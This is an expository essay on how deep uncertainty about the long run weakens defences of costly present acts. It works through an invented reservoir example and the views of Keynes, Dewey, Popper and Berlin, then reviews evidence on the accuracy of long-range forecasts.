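# How Deep Uncertainty About the Long Run Weakens the Case for Costly Means

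## The argument and its premises

People often defend a harm done today by claiming it will bring about a far greater good much later. States have flooded valleys and started wars on such grounds, and revolutionaries have accepted bloodshed for a society that none of them expected to see. Much of the debate over these defences is about the moral question of who may make whom suffer and for what, but part of it is about evidence. The harm is usually near and easy to document, while the claim that it will lead to the promised good, and to nothing worse, is about a distant future of which people know little. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have studied this difference in evidence, which is the basis of an argument against confidence in such defences.

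A costly means is an act that, on good evidence, imposes a serious harm, loss or risk now, and that its defenders justify by the good it will lead to. That good is the distant end, which is either far in the future or far removed from anything we have evidence about.

In an invented case, the reservoir plan, a government proposes to clear a town and flood its valley so that the region will have water in a century, when planners expect a much drier climate. Losing their homes and livelihoods would reduce the townspeople's wellbeing by 1,000 units. If the plan succeeds, the people of the next century gain 100,000 units. Nobody can measure wellbeing this precisely, but the units let us add up the loss and the gain.

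That sum is the plan's expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that the reservoir either succeeds, with probability p, or achieves nothing. The town pays its 1,000 units in both cases, so the plan is worth 100,000p − 1,000. This equals zero when p is 1 percent, the break-even probability, above which the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Because that probability is so low, a defender can admit that the reservoir will probably fail, put its chances at 3 percent, and still report an expected gain of 2,000 units.

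The pattern is old. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, found it in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though knowledge may be unobtainable. Jeffrey gave knowledge a utility of 1,000 "for amusement" and calculated that inquiry would be rational at a probability as low as 0.001. In that example the worst outcome is wasted effort. Jeffrey added that commitments of this kind can also do damage if the hope behind them is false, and for the reservoir this changes the sum. The dam might draw a large city into the valley below it and then fail. Let such a backfire, an outcome in which the act makes the distant future worse, cost 100,000 units and have probability q. The plan is then worth

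100,000(p − q) − 1,000.

To break even, the chance of success (p) must now exceed the chance of backfire (q) by one percentage point. Suppose that the engineers and historians who study dams can only place p and q between 0 and 5 percent each. If p is 5 percent and q is 0, the plan is worth +4,000. If the two are reversed, it is worth −6,000. If we assume that p and q are equal, they cancel and the plan is worth −1,000, but whether ignorance justifies that assumption is disputed.

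### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. The cost of a costly means is near and well evidenced.
2. The defence of the act rests on a distant end.
3. The evidence that the means will produce the end, without offsetting harm, is thin.
4. Confidence that a costly act is justified needs evidence in proportion to the cost.

It follows that confidence in the justification is unwarranted.

Premises 1 and 2 mainly identify the kind of act in question. The disagreements are over whether the evidence is thin, which will vary from case to case, and how much evidence a costly act needs. The conclusion is about confidence. A defender of the reservoir isn't justified in being sure that it is worth the loss of a town, and an opponent isn't justified in being sure that it will do more harm than good, since the range runs up to +4,000. The conclusion doesn't settle what the government should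 do, because leaving the town where it is will also have effects a century from now, and the claim that uncertainty is a reason to hold back needs a separate argument.

### Long odds and unknown odds

Thin evidence is different from a small chance of success. A roulette player who bets on one number has long odds but knows them exactly. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes the economist Frank Knight, who made this distinction a century ago. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, and held that the unmeasurable kind is so different that it needs a separate name. John Maynard Keynes gave examples of both in 1937. He did not consider roulette uncertain in his sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters included the prospect of a European war and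 the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability on such matters.

Later researchers call the severe form deep uncertainty. RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, says it exists when experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model of a system, the probabilities to use in it, or how to value the outcomes. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, decline to define the term but list its usual features: a severe lack of evidence or an unclear balance of it, no knowledge of frequencies or chances, and unawareness of things that bear on the decision. For this argument, deep uncertainty means that the evidence determines neither the probabilities nor a full list of the possible outcomes.

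The missing outcomes are the harder problem. Standard decision theory begins with a list of possible states of the world and gives no weight to anything off the list. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) add a residual state for whatever the decision maker has failed to think of. They give it no probability, because their theory is meant for people who cannot form credible ones. Instead, each state, including the residual one, gets a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, and these degrees need not add up to 1. The decision maker then sets bounds on how good or bad the residual state could be. The reservoir plan is a mild case, with three possible outcomes and a ceiling of 5 percent on two of them. A real government planning for the next century would have neither a complete list of outcomes nor such a ceiling, and an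 unlisted outcome could push the result below −6,000 or above +4,000.

A long wait often brings deep uncertainty, but Keynes's examples show that either can occur without the other. Life expectancy concerns events decades away, yet actuaries predict it well because they have records of millions of lives. In 1937, Keynes could not assign a probability to a European war that was two years away. An end due next year may therefore be distant in the relevant sense if nothing like it has happened before.

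### How much evidence a costly act needs

The classic source for the fourth premise is the philosopher Richard Rudner's paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form. The claim that the reservoir will leave the region better off is also a hypothesis, and if it is wrongly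 accepted, a town will be lost without that benefit.

Jeffrey disagreed, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that the stakes should come in only when somebody chooses an action. The same evidence that a vaccine is free of live virus might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children, so no single amount of evidence is "enough" to accept the hypothesis itself. If this is right, the size of the cost changes the break-even point but not what anyone should believe about the reservoir.

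Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This reply leaves the matter unsettled, because someone can assign a probability without regarding that as accepting anything. A concession in Jeffrey's own paper supports the premise better. He reported that the most influential school of statistics at the time saw many cases in which no numerical probability can be justified. Where none can be justified, the expert has no single probability to give the decision maker, and the division of labour that Jeffrey proposed fails.

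The premise also holds in Jeffrey's terms. A person may be confident that an act is worth its cost only if p − q is above the break-even point across the whole range that the evidence leaves open. If the benefit is fixed at 100,000 units, the required margin is proportional to the cost. It is half a percentage point if clearing the town costs 500 units and three points if it costs 3,000. This version doesn't require values to enter into the assessment of evidence.

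A defender can shrink the required margin, which is the cost divided by the benefit, by promising a larger benefit. If the reservoir would bring 100 million units, p need exceed q by only a thousandth of a percentage point. But an act that can do that much good can often do harm on the same scale. If the possible harm grows along with the benefit, and the evidence still places p and q between 0 and 5 percent, the plan's expected value could be anywhere from about −5 million to about +5 million units. The larger benefit therefore lowers the required margin but makes it much harder to tell whether the plan meets it. If a defender can show that the possible harm does not grow with the possible good, this reply fails, and the enormous benefit does weaken the demand for evidence.

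Public bodies already apply a milder version of the premise. Under the UK government's *Green Book 2026*, its guidance on appraising public projects, officials should match the effort they put into a proposal to its scale, cost, complexity and risk. This rule governs how thoroughly they investigate, so they could follow it fully, spend years appraising the reservoir, and still finish with a range from −6,000 to +4,000.

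### Unacknowledged risk

Defenders of a costly means seldom publish such a range. The defender of the reservoir who reports a gain of 2,000 units has made no arithmetical error, and the evidence allows that figure. But a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the same evidence also allows a loss six times the cost of clearing the town. Unacknowledged risk is the gap between the single figure a defender reports and the range the evidence allows.

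The economist Charles Manski (2018) documented the habit in official forecasts in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*. In 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office and a congressional tax committee predicted that the Obamacare health reform and a companion law would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 they predicted that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would cut deficits by $337 billion. The 2017 letter acknowledged that its estimate was uncertain, but neither figure came with a range. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who said of the related practice of forecasting tax revenue that forecasters could often honestly report a figure twice or half as large. An error of that size would put the $138 billion saving anywhere between $69 billion and $276 billion, a wide range that still contains only savings. The range for the reservoir, over a horizon ten times as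 long, includes both gains and losses.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, presents partial identification as a way to make policy without choosing among theories that fit the data equally well. The method starts with assumptions weak enough to be credible, reports the bounds that follow, and only then shows what stronger assumptions add. For the reservoir, the bounds on p and q alone give a range of −6,000 to +4,000. Assuming that backfire is impossible narrows the range to −1,000 to +4,000. Also assuming that success has a probability of exactly 3 percent, perhaps because 3 percent of some older and smaller dams met their aims, reduces the range to a single value of +2,000. These two assumptions, not the evidence, rule out a loss.

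Analysts have reasons to give a single number. An econometrician once told Manski that a client "needs a point", and planning for one future takes less work than planning for many. Manski accepts that a single number simplifies decisions, but replies that it can also make them worse when the certainty is not credible. Keynes had noticed the same temptation, writing that because people have to act, they behave as though they had a proper sum of advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability.

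### Discounting, moral prohibitions and the maxim about ends

Several better-known objections to costly means resemble this argument but rest on different grounds. One is that future welfare counts for less, whereas the argument from thin evidence gives a unit of wellbeing in a hundred years the same weight as a unit today. The UK government's standard discount rate is 3.5 percent a year, which its *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks into 2 percent for expected growth in consumption, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 0.5 percent for pure time preference. Only the last 0.5 percent treats wellbeing as worth less merely because it comes later. Over a century, that 0.5 percent rate shrinks the reservoir's 100,000 units to about 61,000. It shrinks the backfire equally, so the plan is now worth between roughly −4,000 and +2,000, and we still don't know whether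 it does good. Kollin and colleagues add that a discount rate depends on when an effect occurs, whereas a person can know less about an early effect than about a later one.

A Kantian prohibition on using people as mere means also doesn't depend on the evidence. Someone who holds that the government may not sacrifice the townspeople for others will object even if success is certain and the plan is worth 99,000 units. The argument from thin evidence gives no reason to object in that case. But if the townspeople all volunteer to leave, the prohibition doesn't apply, because nobody is using them against their will. The argument from thin evidence still does, because their confidence that the sacrifice will do enough good to justify it may be unwarranted.

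The argument also does not depend on the maxim that ends never justify means. The American philosopher John Dewey (1938) rejected that maxim in *On Their Morals and Ours*, a reply to the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky. Dewey agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means. He held that a sincere belief that an act will lead to the liberation of mankind is therefore not enough, and that the believer needs objective grounds for expecting that result. Dewey objected that Trotsky had deduced the necessity of class struggle from a supposed law of history, and so had excused himself from examining what the struggle would produce. Dewey did not rule out class struggle, but he wanted its defenders to compare it with other means, and to compare the different ways of waging it, by their likely results.

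## Certain sacrifice for a doubtful end in Herzen, Keynes, Popper and Berlin

Dewey's demand for evidence was one of several attempts to explain what is wrong with sacrificing people now for a remote good. Others came from the Russian exile Alexander Herzen around the revolutions of 1848, the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1904, the philosopher Karl Popper in the 1940s and the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin in 1988. Their conclusions are very similar, and Berlin quoted Herzen in support of his own. But they start from different premises, so an objection that works against one may not work against the others.

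### Herzen and the infinitely remote goal

Herzen left Russia in 1847 and was in Paris in June 1848, when the army crushed a workers' rising. His book about those years, *From the Other Shore*, begins with a dialogue in which an older man questions a younger man's faith in progress. The older man asks for whom people are working if progress is the goal. In the passage as quoted by Philosophy Break, he compares the living to caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. He says an infinitely remote goal "is no goal, only a deception", and that a real goal has to be nearer and should give the worker at least a wage or some pleasure in the work.

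The reasoning seems to be that working towards a goal makes sense only if somebody eventually enjoys the result. Progress has no last stage, so the goal recedes as people approach it. If every generation works only for the next, the sacrifices never benefit anyone.

None of this depends on how likely success is, but it does depend on each generation passing on what it receives without enjoying it. Suppose instead that each generation gives up 10 units of wellbeing to provide the next with 20. The first generation loses 10 and every later one gains 10, even though the sacrifices never end. Herzen's charge of deception therefore applies to a movement that tells every generation in turn to wait, but not to ordinary saving or building.

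It also doesn't fit the reservoir plan, because the plan's benefit has a date. If the dam works, people will drink the water in a hundred years. Only Herzen's complaint about the caryatids still applies, since the townspeople bear the burden while others enjoy the benefit. That complaint is moral and would hold even if success were certain.

The book also contains a premise about evidence. The older man says that history improvises without a libretto, so nobody can read the ending in advance. If he is right, no one can guarantee that the dancers will ever arrive. This is a reason to doubt promises about the next century, but we can't infer from it how much to doubt them. A planner who puts the reservoir's chances at 3 percent has already allowed for a good deal of doubt.

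None of these lines can safely be treated as Herzen's settled doctrine. Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, a Japanese study of *From the Other Shore*, calls the book's contents very contradictory and warns against identifying the older man with Herzen himself. Elsewhere in his own book, Herzen cheers on "chaos and destruction" because they will sweep away an old world that is holding back the future.

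### Keynes and the weakness of prediction

At 21, Keynes wrote a prize essay on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky printed part of it in *The Essential Keynes*. Burke was timid about causing harm now for the sake of future benefits, and Keynes thought him largely right. Keynes argued that people can predict so little of the remote consequences of their actions that it is seldom wise to give up a present benefit for a doubtful future one. It can seldom be right, he wrote, to impose a generation of hardship on a nation for the sake of a supposed golden age.

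Keynes objected to sacrificing one generation for a later one because nobody can foresee what the sacrifice will bring, so his objection would disappear if forecasting became good enough. Unlike Herzen's older man, he had no objection in principle to one generation working for another. Eich, in *Are we all dead in the long run?*, stresses that Keynes did not count later generations as less important either.

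Keynes also stated the objection more strongly: "We can never know enough to make the chance worth taking." His premise doesn't support "never", because slight knowledge may be enough when the possible gain is large, as the reservoir's break-even probability of 1 percent shows. If engineers could establish that the chance of success was at least 3 percent and the chance of backfire at most 1 percent, the plan would be worth at least 1,000 units, even though they would still know very little about the next century. "Seldom" is easier to defend, but it depends on how accurate such forecasts have been, and Keynes gave no record of them.

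Keynes did anticipate that a revolutionary might point to past upheavals that led to lasting good. He replied that such cases are no argument for upheavals in general. To estimate the chance that the next upheaval will succeed, we would also need to count those that brought only suffering.

Keynes had a further reason for agreeing with Burke. He thought politicians have a duty to secure the present wellbeing of the community in their care, and should not run large risks for the future because they aren't competent to do so. This leaves room for exceptions. On Keynes's account, Burke accepted that war is sometimes necessary as a means, but thought only a great cause could justify it.

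Keynes later used the essay's seemingly conservative reasoning against conservative policy. His remark that "in the long run we are all dead" comes from a 1923 book on money, in which he criticised economists who said that prices would eventually settle. As Eich reads him, those who demanded austerity on such grounds resembled the French revolutionaries in asking for sacrifices now in return for a distant state of balance. They could not say whether it would arrive in twelve months or seven years.

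### The evils of the transition

Keynes added a condition that applies even if we know that a new state of affairs would be better than the old one. To justify the change, the new state must be "sufficiently better to make up for the evils of the transition". Reformers often compare the society they have with the society they want and leave out the transition.

The reservoir plan has the same omission. Its cost of 1,000 units includes the loss of homes and livelihoods, but not the harm done during construction. Suppose construction takes ten years, and accidents, unrest and lawsuits add 250 units a year. The total cost rises to 3,500 units, and the break-even probability rises from 1 percent to 3.5 percent. For a defender who puts the chance of success at 3 percent and ignores backfire, an expected gain of 2,000 units becomes an expected loss of 500.

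The evils of transition have this effect because people suffer them whether or not the end arrives, so they count in full, while the gain counts only in proportion to its probability. If the building work takes twenty years, the total cost reaches 6,000 units. The evidence put the chance of success at no more than 5 percent, so the expected benefit cannot exceed 5,000 units. The plan now loses at least 1,000 units at any probability in that range, and we no longer need to know which one is correct. A better estimate of the next twenty years can therefore settle whether the plan is worthwhile, even when no forecast of the next century could.

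A defender may answer that a lasting improvement will eventually make up for any losses in the transition. If the reservoir's 100,000 units are spread evenly over a hundred years, three and a half years of water would make up for a transition loss of 3,500. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the dam works and that the region still needs it. A longer period of benefit reduces the required margin but requires us to forecast more. Keynes himself thought Burke had taken the doctrine too far. If we count every disturbance and ignore how long a benefit may last, we will reject almost any reform.

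The more serious reply is that, although Keynes wrote of sacrificing a present benefit, many people who join revolutions have little left to lose. They already make sacrifices under the existing order, and they will go on making them every year that nothing changes.

We can account for this by using an act's net harm, which is the harm it does minus the harm people would suffer without it. If malaria in the valley would do the townspeople 3,000 units of harm if they stayed, the net harm of moving them, with a ten-year transition, falls from 3,500 to 500 units, and the break-even probability falls to half a percent. If malaria would do them 4,000 units of harm, clearing the town is worthwhile even if nobody ever builds the dam.

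In that case, however, the defence rests on relief from a disease, which people can observe within a few years, rather than on a distant end. The reply therefore makes a strong case for ending the misery but a weak one for any long-range programme its leaders attach to it. It also works only if the act relieves the misery and no smaller sacrifice would. Draining the marsh, for example, might cure the malaria without destroying the town.

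### What Dewey asked of Trotsky

Revolutionaries have often defended themselves by appealing to both present misery and a distant end. Leon Trotsky's 1938 essay *Their Morals and Ours* is an unusually explicit defence, and Dewey's reply tests how much of the argument someone can accept without giving up revolution.

Dewey and Trotsky already knew each other. Novack (1965) recounts that Dewey chaired the commission that held hearings in Mexico in April 1937 and cleared Trotsky of the charges against him in the Moscow trials. Trotsky's essay appeared in *The New International* in June 1938, and Dewey's criticism, *Means and Ends*, appeared there in August. Trotsky wanted to write a reply, but other work kept him from it.

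Trotsky wrote that a means can be justified only by its end, and that the end must be justified too. In his view, an end is justified if it leads to more human power over nature and to the abolition of some people's power over others. Even then, he permitted only means that "really" lead to the liberation of mankind. In a passage that Workers Vanguard reprints, he ruled out methods that set workers against one another, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or replace their confidence in themselves with worship of leaders. These exclusions are partly claims about cause and effect, since a movement that teaches people to worship leaders is unlikely to free them from domination.

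Dewey and Trotsky agreed on a good deal. *Our Morals and Theirs*, an essay comparing them, points out that both thought means and ends depend on each other, and that Dewey accepted Trotsky's standard for judging ends.

Dewey traced Trotsky's failure to examine the results of class struggle to an ambiguity in the word "end". It can mean an act's actual consequences or an "end-in-view", the idea of a result that guides someone's choices. A person's idea of a finished house is not the house, although it helps in building one. When people let the end-in-view justify the means, they feel no need to check the actual consequences. If the government lets its picture of a green valley in a hundred years justify clearing the town, it will see no need to examine what the dam will do.

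Dewey compared Trotsky's deduction from class struggle, "the law of all laws", to the reasoning of a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no reason to study any more patients. Dewey had also argued that the inference would fail even if the law were true, so it would not help a Marxist to answer that the law summarises a great deal of historical evidence. A law that fixes which means people will use also fixes what will follow from them, and nothing in it guarantees that the result will be liberation. Evidence that classes have always struggled therefore doesn't show whether the next struggle will leave people freer.

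Dewey then suggested that this way of choosing means might help explain the course the revolution had taken in the Soviet Union, but he did not examine the history.

His position also has a gap. He asked for consequences to be examined as far as humanly possible, but did not say how much evidence would be enough, or what a movement should do when nothing like its plan has been tried. His demand is easy to meet for a new factory law but perhaps impossible for a new society.

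### Popper and learning from error

Popper explained why the evidence Dewey wanted is so hard to get for some projects. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted two ways of reforming a society. The utopian engineer settles on a blueprint of the ideal state and then looks for a way to build it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst and most urgent evils and tries to reduce them one institution at a time, for example with unemployment insurance or a new kind of court. Popper expected both to make mistakes and didn't claim that the piecemeal engineer predicts better. He argued that only the piecemeal engineer is in a position to find and correct those mistakes.

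His argument, which he developed further in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), begins with the number of things that change at once. Suppose a government builds the reservoir, moves the townspeople into new cities, redistributes the farmland and introduces six other measures in the same decade. If harvests then fall, any of the nine measures could be responsible, or some combination of them. The government has observed only one of the 512 possible ways of keeping or dropping them. It learns little from the experience, because it can blame the land reform only by relying on theories it held before it started.

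Large changes also have more unintended side effects. The planners must respond to these as they appear and end up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning". The society they are building is then no longer the one in the blueprint, so any evidence for the blueprint no longer supports what they are doing.

Delay makes matters worse. A century allows twenty rounds of trial and correction if each reform shows its effects in five years, but only one if the benefit takes the whole century to arrive. The people who started the plan will be dead by then, and Popper noted that their successors may not share their ideal. If each generation changes the plan, the early sacrifices may have served a goal that no one still pursues.

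The last step is political. Rebuilding a whole society causes many people hardship for years, so the planners will hear constant complaints. They cannot stop for every complaint, and they come to treat complaints as obstruction. When they suppress unreasonable objections, they also suppress reasonable ones, including reports that a measure has failed. Popper thought even a benevolent dictator would do this.

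In probability theory, a report is evidence of success only if it is more likely when things are going well than when they are going badly. If local officials will announce a good harvest whether or not there was one, because they would go to prison for reporting a bad one, the announcement should not change anyone's estimate of the harvest, and planners may receive thousands of such reports a year without learning anything from them.

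Keynes had moved towards a similar view. In 1942, writing about rebuilding after the war, he urged people not to fear "large and bold schemes", which seems to contradict his essay on Burke. Eich reconciles the two by pointing to Keynes's belief in open experiment. Keynes wanted many semi-independent bodies to try different things, and he thought that experiments needed "free and remorseless criticism" to be safe.

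The usual objection to Popper is that some reforms cannot be made piecemeal. A half-built dam holds no water, and a country cannot change the side of the road it drives on one district at a time. In economics, the theory of the second best shows that removing one distortion can make things worse while others remain, so a series of small steps may do harm even when the full reform would help.

Popper partly answered this when he wrote that the piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how large a reform needs to be, while the utopian has decided in advance that everything must change. A more complete answer is that the size of a reform and the remoteness of its results are different obstacles. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, made on one morning in September 1967, was indivisible and covered the whole country. But it changed one rule, and the authorities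 could count accidents within days. Popper's argument applies with full force only where a project is indivisible, slow to show results and closed to criticism.

The reservoir has the first two of these features even in a free country. Popper's argument shows only that building the dam won't produce evidence in time to correct a mistake. The dam may still succeed, but its defender needs good evidence beforehand, from other dams or from well-tested climate models. Popper also said in a 1947 lecture that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones. This moral claim is much like Herzen's, and someone who rejects it can still accept everything Popper wrote about learning from error.

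### Berlin's exception

When Berlin gave his lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal* in 1988, he could look back on most of a century of such projects. His best-known passage comments on Herzen's. Berlin said we can be sure of "the reality of the sacrifice, the dying and the dead", while the ideal they die for remains unrealised. He answered the old excuse that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs by saying that people break the eggs and get into the habit of breaking them, but no omelette appears.

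A sacrifice can be justified even when the loss is certain and the benefit is not. A farmer who sows grain gives up food for a harvest that may fail, and a patient who has surgery accepts certain pain for a likely cure, but neither acts wrongly. The passage therefore needs a further premise about how uncertain the ideal is, and Berlin supplied one that Herzen, Keynes and Popper had not relied on.

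Berlin believed that genuine values conflict. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and justice sometimes excludes mercy. He therefore thought the idea of a society that fully realised every good was incoherent. If he was right, the chance of achieving such a society is zero, and a larger promised benefit can't make up for that. People who believe in a perfect final state will think any sacrifice for it is justified, and Berlin blamed this belief for the worst crimes of the twentieth century.

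This premise is powerful against the goal of a perfect society but has no force against modest goals, such as a region having enough water or a society becoming somewhat better, because these are coherent. In such cases Berlin had to rely on uncertainty. He said that we cannot legislate for the unknown "consequences of consequences of consequences", and that drastic acts seldom have the results people expect. This argument is close to Keynes's, and like Keynes, Berlin appealed to history in general terms without counting cases.

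The simple sum leaves out the effect of habit, which he remarks on. The sacrifice for the reservoir was fixed in advance, but a government that has cleared one town may find it easier to clear another, particularly if admitting failure would mean that the first clearance was for nothing. If it clears two more towns with the same loss each time before giving up, the sacrifice totals 3,000 units, and the break-even probability should have been 3 percent from the start.

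Berlin allowed that coercion and sacrifice may be justified if the goal is short-term, people's plight is desperate enough, and it truly requires such measures. A city that requisitions private grain during a siege could meet all three conditions. He even accepted that revolutions, wars and assassinations may be necessary in desperate situations, as long as those responsible remember they may be mistaken.

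These conditions make sense if the underlying worry is about evidence. People can soon see whether a near goal has been reached. When the need is desperate, inaction also does serious harm, so acting does less net harm, and people who look for milder means can find out which sacrifices are unnecessary. But any movement can call its own circumstances desperate, and governments have often announced one short emergency after another while pursuing a remote goal. Someone applying Berlin's test would have to ask whether each measure relieves the present emergency by itself, without counting the benefits promised for the future.

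The exception also doesn't cover needs that are not desperate yet. In the reservoir plan the drought is a century away, and the townspeople's present plight doesn't require a dam. Berlin's wording therefore doesn't allow the government to force them out, even if hydrologists become almost certain that the drought will come and that a reservoir would relieve it. By the time the need is desperate, it may be too late to build the reservoir.

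## The record of long-range forecasts and of policies built on them

Keynes and Berlin both thought that people can seldom foresee the remote results of their actions, but neither counted how often they do. Researchers have since checked long-range forecasts against what happened. Their findings are relevant to the third premise, that the evidence linking a costly means to its distant end is weak. However, the findings cover few forecasts, and almost none for more than 25 years ahead.

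### Forecasts that nobody can score

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019) searched past studies for a track record of such forecasts and commissioned a new study, but reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he learned little from any of them.

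Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964 one forecaster predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check, and it was about ten parts per million too high. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check for lack of records. Researchers judging a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000 had to guess, because neither of their two sources had figures for that year.

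Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for a forecaster who was 50 percent sure of each, but a poor one for a forecaster who was 90 percent sure. A forecaster can also build an impressive record by predicting only safe things. A fair test therefore needs a simple rule for comparison, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, but Muehlhauser rarely found one.

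Outside fields like astronomy, nobody has a good record of making hundred-year forecasts, so a planner who relies on such a forecast can't cite a record to support it. This matters for the third premise, which is about how much evidence there is. It doesn't show that long-range forecasts fail, since a few famous blunders are no better evidence than a few famous successes.

### Expert forecasts after 25 years

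The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by collecting precise, numerical forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used outcomes known by 2022 to score predictions that 13 forecasters had made in 1988 and another 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of border changes or secessions in 40 cases.

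The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability of change equal to how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

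| Average Brier score at 25 years | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The forecasters beat both rules on both subjects, so some political events can be predicted to some degree 25 years ahead. Specialists on nuclear weapons did especially well. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9 percent to the others. At five years, though, they only tied with the simple rules. On borders, specialists were no better than other forecasters, and errors grew with time two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

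In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues accepted an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. He argued that a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what they are, while borders change for many local reasons, so knowing about one dispute may not help with the next. If he is right, how well an event can be forecast depends on how regular its causes are as well as how far away it is.

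The researchers chose questions about things that change slowly but not too rarely, on which they thought forecasters had a fair chance. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasts of catastrophes are also hard to judge by their scores. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11 percent to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18 percent. The specialists got the better score because no such attack occurred, but we can't tell from 25 years without one whether the danger was small or the world was lucky. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same average, about 40 percent, and individuals in both disagreed widely, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't narrow the estimate for the century.

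Economic forecasts can be tested over longer horizons because the records go back further. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West tested six statistical models on ten economic variables from up to 18 countries, using only data from before each forecast period to make the forecast. They checked whether the models were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. They concluded that good calibration is possible up to 25 years ahead but not 50. Even a well-calibrated forecast can have a range too wide to be useful. At 50 years the width of the range was also unreliable, and the reservoir's planners need a forecast for 100 years.

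### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts for 2100 can't be fully checked until then, but one possible way to judge the forecasters sooner is to compare their accuracy on shorter-term questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the chances of threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

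The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the scores. Superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 percent. Three other questions were about how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these three and the Olympiad question, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

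Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected faster progress than occurred, so telling them to expect faster change would not fix their forecasts. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the specialists' was 60 times.

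Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple forecast of no change or of continuing trends. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the forecast that trends would continue.

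Forecasters who did well on the short-range questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of the risks by 2100. More questions come due in 2030 and may reveal a pattern, but so far a good short-range record is weak support for a forecaster's estimates of long-term risk, including the estimates of AI risk that people use in decisions.

These results make it harder to defend a costly means by citing the credentials of those who predict its benefits. They make it just as hard to justify dismissing a distant possibility because good forecasters consider it unlikely. A planner who relied on the superforecasters in 2022 and ignored the possibility of AI mathematicians would have had to deal with them three years later.

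### Predicting what an act will change

Most of these forecasts were about events. Defending a costly means requires predicting its effect, which is the difference between what will happen if people go ahead and what would happen if they don't. Even if the planners correctly predict that the region will have plenty of water in a century, that doesn't show that the reservoir is worth building, because the region might have plenty without it, perhaps from desalination.

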